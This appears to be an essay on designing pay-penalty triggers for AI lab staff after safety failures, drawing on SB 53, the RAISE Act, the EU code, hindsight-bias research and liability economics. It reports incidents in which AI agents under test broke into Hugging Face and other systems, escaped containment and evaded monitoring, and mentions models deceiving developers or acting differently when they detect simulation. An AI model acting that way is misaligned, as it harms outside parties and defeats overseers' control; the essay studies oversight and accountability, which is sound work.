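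These cases could help a pay committee by preserving evidence. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and other states have asked the company to keep internal documents, Axios reports. But a lab facing lawsuits may hesitate to record that an employee was negligent, since its opponents could use the finding against it. The FTC is also examining a company's conduct, while a pay committee has to judge individuals. It could establish that a company misled consumers about its safeguards without identifying who approved the restart on 7 July.

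## Choosing which events count

A board could hardly ignore a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but most failures at AI labs attract less attention. Whether anyone loses pay for them will depend on wording the lab adopted years earlier. The obvious candidates for events that count are a breach of written safety policy, a skipped or shortened evaluation, a safety incident, and the release of a model that later turns out to have been dangerous. Whether anyone was at fault has to be decided separately.

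### Breach of a written safety policy

A lab could start with this wording:

> A person takes or approves an action that breaks a mandatory requirement of a listed safety policy, in the version that applies to the decision, without a valid written waiver.

The word "listed" is there because a lab can have more than one safety framework, as Anthropic does. "Mandatory" separates promises from the aims and descriptions that most frameworks also contain.

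This trigger covers the widest range of failures, including missing safeguards, weak security and late system cards, but not conduct that the policy does not mention. OpenAI wrote its rules on who may restart a halted test only after the Hugging Face incident, so whoever approved the restart on 7 July may not have broken any written rule.

The lab also writes the rule used to judge its staff. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53, does little to constrain what that rule says. It requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill calls "very light-touch". A lab could promise in its framework to test for dangerous capabilities "as appropriate", and its staff could then satisfy the rule with almost any test.

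### How penalties could weaken the policy

A pay penalty gives executives a personal reason to prefer vague wording, and an executive may sit on the committee that approves the wording. Suppose she holds $10 million of unvested shares and would lose half of them for a proven breach. If the chance of that is 10% under a precise rule, her expected loss is $500,000. If vaguer wording cuts the chance to 1%, her expected loss falls to $50,000.

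SB 53 gives the company a weaker version of the same incentive, since its maximum penalty is $1 million. By comparison, half of the unvested shares Dario Amodei held at the end of 2025 would have been worth about $71 million at Anthropic's listing price.

No direct evidence shows how executives would respond to a pay penalty, but the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic suggests the risk is real. The company's separate compliance framework also suggests this, though a lawyer might sensibly keep legal duties apart from voluntary ambitions anyway.

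A lab can also amend a precise rule just before it would constrain a decision. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and the law sets no waiting period between a change and a release. A lab could therefore loosen a rule, release a model the next day and publish its justification weeks later. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticizes developers' ability to revise their commitments "at will". It proposes that a regulator set minimum standards whose safety margins could never be reduced.

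A company can do much of this itself by specifying which version of its policy applies. That should be the version in force when the person made the decision, but this alone would not stop the company from amending the policy the day before. A looser requirement should therefore count only once the lab has published it for thirty days, while a stricter one should apply immediately. The same should apply to official interpretations. OpenAI's explanation of its misalignment rule appeared in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card itself, so it would have come too late to cover that release.

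This works only if the version history is reliable. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is a good model. Companies that sign it must attach a changelog to every update of their framework, with a version number, the date, and an account of what changed and why.

Departing from policy is sometimes sensible, for example when a testing tool breaks and a better one is available. The lab should allow such departures through written waivers that name the requirement, the reason, the substitute safeguard, the approver and an expiry date. The board should receive each waiver before anyone acts on it. The EU code describes an executive who monitors risk management and does not run research or product development. That person would be a better approver than the head of the product. Staff who honestly relied on a waiver would be protected, but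 the approver would remain answerable for granting it, because otherwise the lab could escape the trigger by waiving everything.

Vagueness is harder to fix than late amendment. New York's original frontier AI bill, which the state senate passed in 2025, required a safety protocol detailed enough for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether it had been followed. A board could apply that standard before it adopts a policy by asking an outside reader which of half a dozen invented cases are breaches. If the reader cannot tell, the rule is too vague to justify taking away anyone's shares. The lab could also write a few minimum requirements into the share awards themselves, so that later changes to the framework would not affect them.

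The EU code also requires a signatory to assess its own framework at least once a year and record "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". A pay committee could start from that list of breaches, although whoever compiles it will be tempted to shorten it once entries can cost colleagues money. An outside audit would help. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, supports annual independent audits of compliance.

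### A skipped or shortened evaluation

A narrower process trigger avoids some of the arguments about what a policy means:

> Without a valid written waiver, the company releases a model or puts it into wide internal use before completing every evaluation in that model's approved test plan, or after giving an evaluation less time, access or computing power than the plan requires.

This is the easiest of the four to prove, because test logs and release approvals are dated. ARI makes a related point about government oversight: testing a model can reveal that it has crossed a danger threshold, but finding out that nobody ran the evaluations requires inspecting the developer's practices.

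Judging whether testing was shortened requires a baseline. The *Safety & Security Chapter of the Code of Practice* gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods, including the time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. OpenAI reportedly spent a week testing GPT-4o, about a quarter of that, though the code came out more than a year later and could not fairly apply. Time is also a crude measure, because a team can do very little during a 20-day evaluation, and better tools may let another team finish properly in ten.

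Staff could run every test badly and still meet this trigger's requirements, because the log would show a completed evaluation. The plan should therefore specify how well the tests must be run. Under the EU code, testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

A product team might also write a short plan, or describe a new model as a minor update that needs no plan. Dropping a test that the previous model had to take should require a waiver. For updates, a lab could borrow the code's definition of a "similarly safe or safer" model. Broadly, a model qualifies if it creates no materially different way of causing harm, scores no higher than an already assessed model on the relevant light benchmarks, and has no other known difference that is likely to raise the risk materially. The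 code allows for minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. An update that does not meet this definition would need the full set of evaluations.

A lab could run every evaluation well, learn that the model is dangerous and still release it without the safeguards its framework requires. Completing the evaluations means little if nobody has to act on the results, so the plan should end with a written decision, by the person approving the release, on what the results require.

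### A safety incident

An outcome trigger starts from what a model did:

> A model that the company or its contractor is developing, testing or using enters a system without the owner's permission, escapes an environment that should contain it, or evades the company's monitoring; or anyone, including a model, takes the company's model weights without permission.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The draft mentions contractors because a lab could otherwise outsource its riskiest tests. It refers to the owner's permission because staff could otherwise argue that hacking was authorised because it was part of a test.

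All the intrusions in the 2026 incidents would meet this definition, and nobody would have to show that a policy covered them. The definition would not cover a customer using a model to commit a crime, or a reckless release that happens to cause no trouble. It would also treat an agent that briefly reaches the internet and does nothing there the same as one that runs code on a stranger's servers.

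Splitting events into two levels would deal with that last problem. An intrusion into an outside system or a theft of weights could allow a pay penalty, while an escape with no outside effect would require only a review. Incident reporting in other industries offers models for this split. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine safety-critical industries on features including mandatory reporting thresholds, voluntary channels and the handling of near misses.

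A lab can defeat an incident trigger by monitoring less, since it will then find fewer incidents and its staff will keep more of their pay. OpenAI was not monitoring its models' reasoning in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's first search of its records missed an incident from January. The scheme should therefore require monitoring and complete records for any test in which a model could cause outside harm, and make missing records a process trigger in their own right.

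### Legal definitions a lab could borrow

Existing laws define incidents so that companies know when to report them to a government. This purpose differs from deciding who loses pay, and it favours a high threshold because regulators do not want a report of every odd test result.

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident": unauthorised access to or theft of model weights that results in "death or bodily injury", harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a pay scheme counted only the first three kinds, nobody would lose shares until someone was hurt or property damage exceeded $1 billion.

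The deception category does not require an injury. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the Hugging Face test fell outside the reporting duty, but the exception arguably doesn't cover it, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking, which is different from deceiving OpenAI. Even then, someone would have to show that the agents' methods were deceptive and revealed the required increase in risk.

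New York's original bill was broader. It covered a "safety incident" that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no harm occurred. Examples included a model acting on its own without a user's request and the escape of its weights. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a blog post about the bill, quotes the bill's definition of critical harm, which starts at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

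The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals that text and adopts California's four categories. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed it on 27 March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that period can start as soon as a developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A lab could use the 72-hour deadline for a separate trigger on late notification without adopting the law's definition of an incident. OpenAI took far longer than 72 hours to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach.

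The EU's version is more confusing. The *Safety & Security Chapter of the Code of Practice* uses the AI Act's definition of "serious incident". As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), that definition covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which the Act's definition does not list. The code could be read as adding these breaches to the Act's definition, or as covering them only when they cause one of the Act's harms.

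Official guidance does not clear this up. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidelines that the Act never defines "incident", and those guidelines apply only to high-risk AI systems. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

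The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026 text), a federal bill, may have the wording closest to what a lab needs. It keeps California's four categories but counts weight theft and loss of control even if no one is killed or injured. It does not define "loss of control", so a lab would have to do that itself.

| Definition | Operative words | Would the Hugging Face break-in count? |
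|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | "causing death or bodily injury" | Not as loss of control; arguable as deception |
| New York's original bill | "increased risk of critical harm" | Probably |
| EU AI Act, with the code | "directly or indirectly leads to" serious harm | Arguable, because the code's deadlines mention cyberattacks |
| FRONTIER Act bill | "Loss of control" | Probably, but the bill does not define the term |

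OpenAI's proposal, published on 2 June 2026, would require reports of "dangerous model behavior", but only for incidents "involving deployed models". The word "deployed" would exclude an incident sixteen days later in which an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to the Medicare statistics.

A lab that borrows any of these definitions should add that a report to a regulator does not by itself show that the trigger has been met. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing", and staff would have reason to delay a report that automatically put their pay at risk.

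### Release of a model later judged dangerous

A lab can write a weak policy, follow it exactly, run every test in a thin plan and still release something it should not have. Only this trigger would reach that case before any incident:

> Within three years of release or first wide internal use, an outside body named in the scheme finds that the model, with the safeguards it then had, created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

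The standard comes from New York's original bill, which would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Willkie, 2025). The final Act imposes transparency and reporting duties but has no such ban. "Unreasonable" leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever makes the finding, but the alternatives may be no better. The US House of Representatives bill, for example, treats risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. An executive whose product has hundreds of millions of users could estimate benefits high enough to justify almost any risk.

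SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A lab that copied this definition could use a dangerous model throughout the company for a year without meeting the trigger, so the draft includes internal use. ARI wants "deployment" to include internal use for much the same reason.

Staff could defeat this trigger by ensuring nobody studies the model after release. They could also choose a sympathetic outside body, or release the model in small steps so that no single step looks dangerous. To prevent this, the lab could keep a copy of each version it releases and have outside testers re-examine it after six and twelve months. The finding could then be the narrower, more factual one that the model had crossed a named capability threshold at release and lacked the safeguards for it. This makes the trigger depend partly on the lab's own thresholds again, so the scheme should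 fix them at the time of the award.

Even the narrower finding may depend on testing methods that did not exist at release, so it is a better reason to open a review than to cut anyone's pay automatically.

### The drafts applied to three cases

The GPT-5.3-Codex release, Google's Deep Think update and the Hugging Face break-in are a useful test because each involves a different kind of dispute.

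| Draft trigger | GPT-5.3-Codex | Deep Think update | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy breach | Probably met: required safeguards were missing | Depends on what tests Google ran | Unclear: the framework may not cover such tests |
| Skipped evaluation | Probably not met: OpenAI ran its cyber tests | Depends on the same test records | Not met: the break-in happened during an evaluation |
| Safety incident | Not met | Not met | Met |
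| Dangerous release | No known finding | No known finding | Not met: the danger arose in testing |

No case clearly meets more than one trigger. The GPT-5.3-Codex release meets the policy trigger but not the evaluation trigger, because the tests took place but OpenAI did not apply the safeguards they called for. A scheme that penalised only skipped evaluations would have treated that release as a success. OpenAI also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but this would count as a skipped evaluation only if the plan had required one.

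Google's case depends on a few internal records under either process trigger. The company said it had run additional safety evaluations, and if it finished them before release, it probably met both requirements. If it did not, the board would have to decide whether the update was large enough to need them. The EU code's comparison with an earlier model would give the board a more definite test than the phrase "material increase in performance".

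Only the incident trigger gives a clear answer for the Hugging Face break-in. It would also have applied in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed internet access that counts as an escape under the draft. With two levels of incident, that discovery would have required a review about six weeks before the break-in, when there was probably little reason to cut anyone's pay.

Judging by these cases, a lab would need at least the policy and incident triggers. The evaluation trigger would be worth adding because a skipped evaluation is much easier to prove. The triggers will sometimes overlap. If Google did skip a required evaluation, that omission would fall under both the policy and evaluation triggers, so the scheme should state that a single failure can lead to only one penalty.

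## Judging late and ambiguous evidence

Suppose a lab releases a model in March 2027, and eighteen months later outside testers find that it gives far more help with hacking than the lab had found in its own evaluations. This finding is a lagging indicator, a sign of failure that appears only after the decision that caused it. By then some of the staff's shares have vested, and some staff may have left. The finding is also ambiguous, because the lab may have tested the model badly or may have tested it as well as anyone could with the tools available in 2027. Banks have developed rules for dealing with the delay. The best evidence on the ambiguity comes from psychology.

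### How long banks can wait

Since October 2025, UK banks have had to defer part of most material risk takers' bonuses for at least four years. The minimum for some senior managers was previously seven. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) chose four years after studying how long the bad results of decisions at banks took to come to light. About 70% did so within four years, but less than half within three. Those figures can't include failures that nobody has discovered, so the true share that comes to light within four years is probably lower.

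A four-year deferral also keeps less pay at risk than it seems to, because awards can vest in instalments. A bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest, or £468,000 of a £1 million bonus. If that vests in four equal yearly instalments, only £117,000 remains unvested after three years, when more than half of the failures in the PRA's data had yet to emerge.

Other rules make up some of the difference. The PRA requires banks to be able to claw back vested pay for at least seven years, which can be extended to ten for senior managers. For lower-paid risk takers the minimum is five years, or one year if the bank did not defer their bonuses. A bank that discovers a failure late can also cut whatever variable pay the person still has at stake, even if she earned it in a different year from the failure. Someone who stays at the bank and receives a new award each year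 will usually have something to lose. If she has left, the bank has to decide whether it is reasonable to pursue her for vested pay.

Banks should also freeze the vesting of all awards to anyone under an investigation that could lead to a pay penalty, until the bank has made a decision and told that person. The engineer who skipped a safety test had $200,000 in unvested shares when her lab found out in June 2028. If the investigation took eight months, another $100,000 would vest in January 2029, but a freeze would let the lab still cancel that money through malus. A freeze would matter even more for an award that vests monthly. About 1.75 million options would vest during a six-month investigation under the vesting schedule of Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao.

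A freeze can hurt innocent people, since the share price may fall before they can sell. The PRA lets a bank release awards early once it is certain it will not need to reduce them. A lab should also set a deadline for each investigation, or managers could keep someone's pay frozen indefinitely without having to prove anything.

### Four years at an AI lab

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and by July it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. At one new model every five months, it would release at least nine during a four-year deferral. Staff could reasonably ask why they should wait so long to be paid for work on a model that nobody uses any more.

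The incidents of 2026 partly support them, because the labs traced all of the known break-ins within about seven months. But break-ins leave traces on other people's systems, while a badly run evaluation may leave no sign until someone uses the ability it missed. Even with those traces, Anthropic's first search overlooked one of its break-ins. No lab has published figures like the PRA's on how long its failures take to surface. Until one does, four years is a sensible starting point, because a lab can easily shorten the vesting period of existing awards but would struggle to lengthen it.

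The pace of releases makes old decisions harder to investigate. After two years, a lab may have retired the model, replaced its testing tools and rewritten its safety framework more than once. Labs should therefore keep each model, its test records and its release approval for as long as they can claw back the pay.

### How knowing the outcome distorts judgment

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The classic evidence for this hindsight bias is in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinted from 1975). Students in Israel read short accounts of real events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. Some also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes, often a false one, as what had happened.

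In one group, students who had not read an outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. Reading an outcome raised its estimated chance in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The relative increase tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the average increase was still 9.2 points.

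Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after early defeats. A board reviewing the Hugging Face break-in would have similar trouble judging the agents' use of a message board, which an OpenAI team noticed in May. The discovery looks like an obvious warning now, but the team might have had many odd results to deal with that month.

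Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) found a moderate effect of about 0.6 standard deviations among 890 people. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a combined effect of only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a second failed replication, but its summary is so similar to the Brazilian study's that both may describe the same data.

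People may also be better at ignoring the outcome than Fischhoff's results suggest. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants first estimated the chance of the actual outcome with hindsight, then estimated it again from the viewpoint of someone who did not know what had happened. Their average estimate fell from 59% to 49%. A board could ask its members for both estimates, which would take almost no effort.

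A related problem, outcome bias, can affect even people who know exactly how likely each outcome was. In the first experiment in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although the risk was the same. The researchers afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven had shown the bias too.

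In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 participants thought they should ignore the outcome, and their ratings also differed by outcome. Most people apparently believe results should count, so a lab would need to explicitly tell its adjudicator not to count them. Choosing an experienced adjudicator may not be enough, since PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* describes the same tendency among experienced pilots.

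Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be fair evidence when the decision-maker knew things the judge does not, especially if she has a motive to hide them. This is a reasonable objection to ignoring outcomes altogether, and it often applies at AI labs, where the staff who approve a release know far more about the model than the board does. If they called an escape very unlikely and one happened within a week, the board has good reason to ask what they knew. But once it has their messages and test results, the escape itself should add little to its judgment.

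### What a warning sign is worth

A board also has to consider how often a warning sign is false. Suppose 5% of releases involve a breach of safety policy, and an indicator, such as a much worse result when outside testers retest the model, flags 80% of those releases and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 releases, it would flag 40 of the 50 with a breach and 95 of the 950 without one. Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, would point to a real breach.

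No lab makes 1,000 releases or knows its true breach rate, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter most.

| Assumption | Breaches flagged | Sound releases flagged | Chance that a flag means a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Only 1% of releases involve a breach | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| The indicator flags 2% of sound releases, not 10% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| A second, independent check as good as the first also raises a flag | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |

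The second check helps a great deal, but only if it is prone to different errors from the first. Two retests with the same faulty tool would often both be wrong. Examining the lab's original test logs would be a much better second check, because the logs could show directly whether staff had skipped a step.

A flag therefore justifies an investigation, but it is a poor reason to take anyone's pay. Even freezing pay after every flag would delay it for staff on 95 sound releases in the example. A lab could spend two weeks checking its records before freezing any pay, unless an award is due to vest within that time. An unflagged release may also be unsound. The indicator misses ten breaches, and the lab would need to audit some unflagged releases at random to have a chance of finding them.

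Boards may also overvalue testing for its own sake. In another of Baron and Hershey's scenarios, a patient had a 5% chance of cancer, and an X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. The X-ray was useless because even a positive result would have raised the chance of cancer to only about 17%, below the 20% at which doctor and patient had agreed to start treatment. Students still rated doctors who ordered it well above doctors who did not. A board could judge an engineer just as unfairly for dropping an equally useless evaluation, so she has good reason to get a written waiver first.

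### Reconstructing the decision

The fairest way to judge a decision is by what the person knew, or could have found out, when she made it. Henriksen and Kaplan (2003), in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, warn that medical investigations anchored to the outcome can miss why staff's actions made sense at the time. A lab could reduce this risk by giving an outside reviewer a file that stops on the day of the decision. The reviewer would estimate the danger and say whether she would have approved the release before learning what happened next.

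Hiding the outcome from the reviewer would be difficult after a famous incident, because she would probably recognise it. The lab could remove the model's name and mix the file with files on several similar decisions that turned out well. If the reviewer criticises them all equally, the problem is probably more the lab's usual practice than one person's judgment. When she can't avoid knowing the outcome, she should still read the staff's reasons first. Aiyer and colleagues cite earlier research in which drawing attention to people's intentions reduced outcome bias.

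The file should include what any skipped test would have revealed, as far as the lab can work it out. Otherwise an engineer who skipped a test that might have shown the model was dangerous could defend herself by saying she didn't know.

These judgments require records made at the time, because people misremember what they expected. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their own predictions shifted towards what had happened. They did not show the usual bias in other respects, and rated the outcomes as less foreseeable afterwards. A release record should therefore include the tests that staff ran, the gaps they knew about, any objections, and a numerical estimate of the main risks. Staff will be tempted to write the record to protect themselves in a future investigation, but it will still be more useful than self-serving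 recollections given after the outcome is known.

Numerical estimates also let the board use outcomes fairly. If a manager puts the risk of an escape at 5% and one happens, that is weak evidence about her judgment, because unlikely events sometimes happen. But if she gives that estimate for twenty tests and six lead to escapes, she has badly underestimated the risk, and the board should ask why.

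### Counting near misses

The PRA's rules cover serious risk-management failures even when they cause a bank no financial loss, and a lab has even more reason to count such failures. In the three Anthropic incidents disclosed in July, only one model stopped after concluding that its target was real. The people who left the internet connection open had no control over which model would stop, so a board that penalised them only for the other two incidents would be basing the penalty on luck.

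The board should judge a near miss by the harm that could reasonably have followed and by what prevented it. The danger was probably small if a second safeguard worked as the lab had planned, but if the only protection was that the model stopped on its own, the board should treat the staff's mistake almost as seriously as one that led to damage. Hindsight can distort this judgment too, because a disaster is easy to imagine after a narrow escape.

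Unlike a bank, a lab can run the same test again if it has kept the model and the test environment. It can repeat the exercise a hundred times on sealed systems and count how often the model carries on with the attack. Five attacks in a hundred runs would suggest a much smaller danger than sixty, although the model may behave differently if it detects the simulation.

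## Deciding whether fault must be shown

Reconstructing a decision can take months, and the board may still reach the wrong verdict. A lab could avoid much of this work with a no-fault trigger, which also leaves people little to argue about, but some of those who lose pay will have done everything right. A fault-based trigger spares most careful people but requires an investigation and a finding that staff can dispute.

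### Lessons from accident law

Courts face a similar choice when one person injures another. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any harm he causes, while under negligence he pays only if he took less care than the law required. Shavell's survey of the economic theory, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), shows that either rule can lead people to take the right amount of care.

Suppose someone spends *x* on care, leaving a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The total expected cost is *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, the injurer bears all of this cost, so he chooses the level of care that minimises it. Under negligence, the court can set that same level as its standard. Meeting the standard is then cheaper than falling short, because an injurer who meets it pays only for his care and not for any accident.

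A court applying strict liability needs to know only what harm occurred and who caused it. To find negligence, it must also know how much care the person took and how much they should have taken. The right amount of care depends on how much each precaution reduces the risk. An AI lab would struggle to work that out, because nobody has reliable figures for how much another week of testing lowers the chance of a break-in.

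Courts also can't observe some kinds of care. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks his rear-view mirror. Similarly, a log may record that an engineer opened every test transcript but not how closely she read them. A fault-based trigger gives her little reason to read closely, whereas a no-fault trigger gives her a reason to do anything that makes a failure less likely.

A negligence rule also gives careful people no reason to limit how often they do something risky. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, used the example of drivers and pedestrians. A driver who always takes due care never has to pay, so he ignores the extra accidents that come from driving more miles. At a lab, the equivalent of miles driven is the number of models released or hazardous tests run. If staff always follow the rules, a fault-based trigger gives nobody a reason to ask whether the lab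 should release six models in four years instead of nine.

That argument is weaker for safety tests, which benefit the public. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how dangerous they were. If the people running such tests could lose pay through bad luck, they might run fewer.

The theory also gives two reasons to prefer fault. First, strict liability exposes injurers to chance, so negligence becomes more attractive when they are less able to bear risk than victims. An engineer whose savings are mostly unvested shares is much less able to bear a large loss than her employer is. Second, holding people liable for harm they did not cause can make them too cautious or drive them out of the activity. A no-fault trigger therefore needs some link between the person and the event.

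Fault-based rules can also make people too cautious. Shavell finds that when courts sometimes misjudge how much care a person took, people tend to take more care than the law requires, to protect themselves against a mistaken verdict. Engineers might repeat useless tests for the same reason. Neither system is clearly cheaper to run, because strict liability produces more cases but each negligence case tends to cost more.

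### A worked case

A hypothetical employee is risk-neutral, meaning that she minds a 1% chance of losing $100,000 exactly as much as a certain loss of $1,000. Taking proper care over a release costs her $30,000 in extra work and missed bonus, and cuts the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 2%.

Under a no-fault trigger with penalty *P*, being careful costs her an average of $30,000 + 0.02*P*, and being careless costs her an average of 0.10*P*. Being careful is cheaper only if 0.08*P* is more than $30,000, so the penalty must be more than $375,000. At that level, a careful employee still loses an average of $7,500 (2% of $375,000) to bad luck.

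Suppose an adjudicator investigates each failure and blames 70% of the careless employees and 10% of the careful ones. A careless employee then has a 7% chance of a penalty (70% of 10%), and a careful one has a 0.2% chance (10% of 2%). The gap is 6.8 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed $30,000 ÷ 0.068, or about $441,000. That is 18% more than under the no-fault trigger, but the careful employee's expected loss falls to about $880.

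A process trigger can work with a much smaller penalty. If the lab's audits detect half of all lapses, whether or not a failure follows, a careless employee has a 50% chance of being penalized, and any penalty above $60,000 is enough to deter carelessness. A careful employee loses nothing, as long as the audits produce no false positives.

The table adds three variations, which change how often the adjudicator or the audit gets it wrong.

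| Trigger | Chance that a careless person pays | Chance that a careful person pays | Penalty must exceed | Careful person's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-fault | 10% | 2% | $375,000 | $7,500 |
| Fault-based, as above | 7% | 0.2% | $441,000 | $880 |
| Fault-based, harsh: blames 90% of the careless and 50% of the careful | 9% | 1% | $375,000 | $3,750 |
| Fault-based, lenient: blames 30% of the careless and none of the careful | 3% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 |
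| Process, detects half of lapses | 50% | 0% | $60,000 | $0 |
| Process, also flags 10% of careful work | 50% | 10% | $75,000 | $7,500 |

Hindsight could easily make an adjudicator harsh, but even the harsh adjudicator halves a careful employee's expected loss. The lenient adjudicator protects careful employees completely, but requires a penalty so large that few employees could pay it. The process trigger also depends heavily on accurate audits. If audits wrongly flag a tenth of careful work, a careful employee expects to lose as much as under the no-fault trigger, although each loss is far smaller.

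The engineer who skipped a safety test had $200,000 in unvested shares when her lab found out. If she had faced the choices in this example, the risk of losing all of those shares would have made carelessness $16,000 more expensive on average under the no-fault trigger and $13,600 under the fault-based one. Both amounts are less than the $30,000 cost of care. Adding clawback of her $200,000 in vested shares would put $400,000 at risk, which is enough for the no-fault trigger but not for the fault-based one. Only the process trigger works with malus alone, and only if care consists of steps that an audit can check.

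Limited pay also weakens Shavell's argument about the amount of activity. If a failure does $10 million of harm and a careful release has a 2% chance of failing, each careful release has an expected cost of $200,000. An employee facing a $375,000 penalty bears only $7,500 of that, so she has good reason to take care over each release but little reason to favour fewer releases. An executive with tens of millions of dollars in unvested shares, however, could face a penalty equal to the full harm.

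If the penalty succeeds and everyone takes care, about 20 out of 1,000 releases would still fail. The no-fault trigger would then penalise about 20 careful people. The fault-based trigger would require 20 investigations and penalise about two careful people. A board that knew this might be reluctant to enforce either rule, and staff who expected it to relent would have less reason to take care.

### What a finding of fault adds

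An employer who cannot see how hard someone works has to rely on signs of it. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gives the example of a machine repairman whose effort affects how long the machine runs before it breaks down. Paying him by running time encourages effort but also makes his pay depend on luck. Holmstrom showed that any additional information about the worker's effort, "however imperfect", can make both sides better off, because the employer can use it to make pay depend less on chance.

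In his model, rewards and penalties should depend on how strongly the evidence suggests that the person did not make the expected effort. In the worked case, a failure is five times as likely after carelessness as after care (10% against 2%), and a failure followed by a finding of fault is 35 times as likely (7% against 0.2%). The finding is therefore well worth having, even though the adjudicator clears 30% of careless people after a failure. If audits never flag careful work, a lapse found by an audit is stronger evidence still, because only a careless person could have produced it.

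The same principle supports giving a break-in little weight once the board has the engineer's messages and test logs, because any extra penalty for the break-in would mostly punish bad luck.

Holmstrom's result assumes that the worker dislikes risk, but the employee in the worked case is risk-neutral. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that an employer gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral worker's effort. In the worked case, for example, the lab could use a no-fault trigger, pay every careful employee an extra $7,500 to make up for the expected loss, and recover the same amount on average through penalties. An investigation would only add to the lab's costs.

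Many real employees would probably give up much more than $7,500 to avoid a 2% chance of losing $375,000, so the lab would have to pay them more to accept a no-fault trigger. This is the main economic argument for investigating fault. Another argument is fairness, since a careful person who loses several years of savings will not be consoled by the scheme working on average.

Holmstrom's proof also relies on the first-order approach, a simplification that considers only small changes in an employee's effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition under which extra information is valuable without that simplification. This matters for a safety scheme because skipping a test altogether is a large change in effort. Neither result covers an employee who edits the logs or lobbies the adjudicator, either of which would make the evidence less informative.

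### A no-fault rule already in force

American listed companies already have to apply a no-fault pay rule when they correct their accounts. Congress's earlier rule, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, required chief executives and chief financial officers to return a year of incentive pay only in cases of misconduct, as Gensler (2021) explains in *Statement On Rules Regarding Clawbacks Of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act extended recovery to three years of pay and to errors of any cause. The SEC, which Gensler chaired, put this into effect through Rule 10D-1 in 2022.

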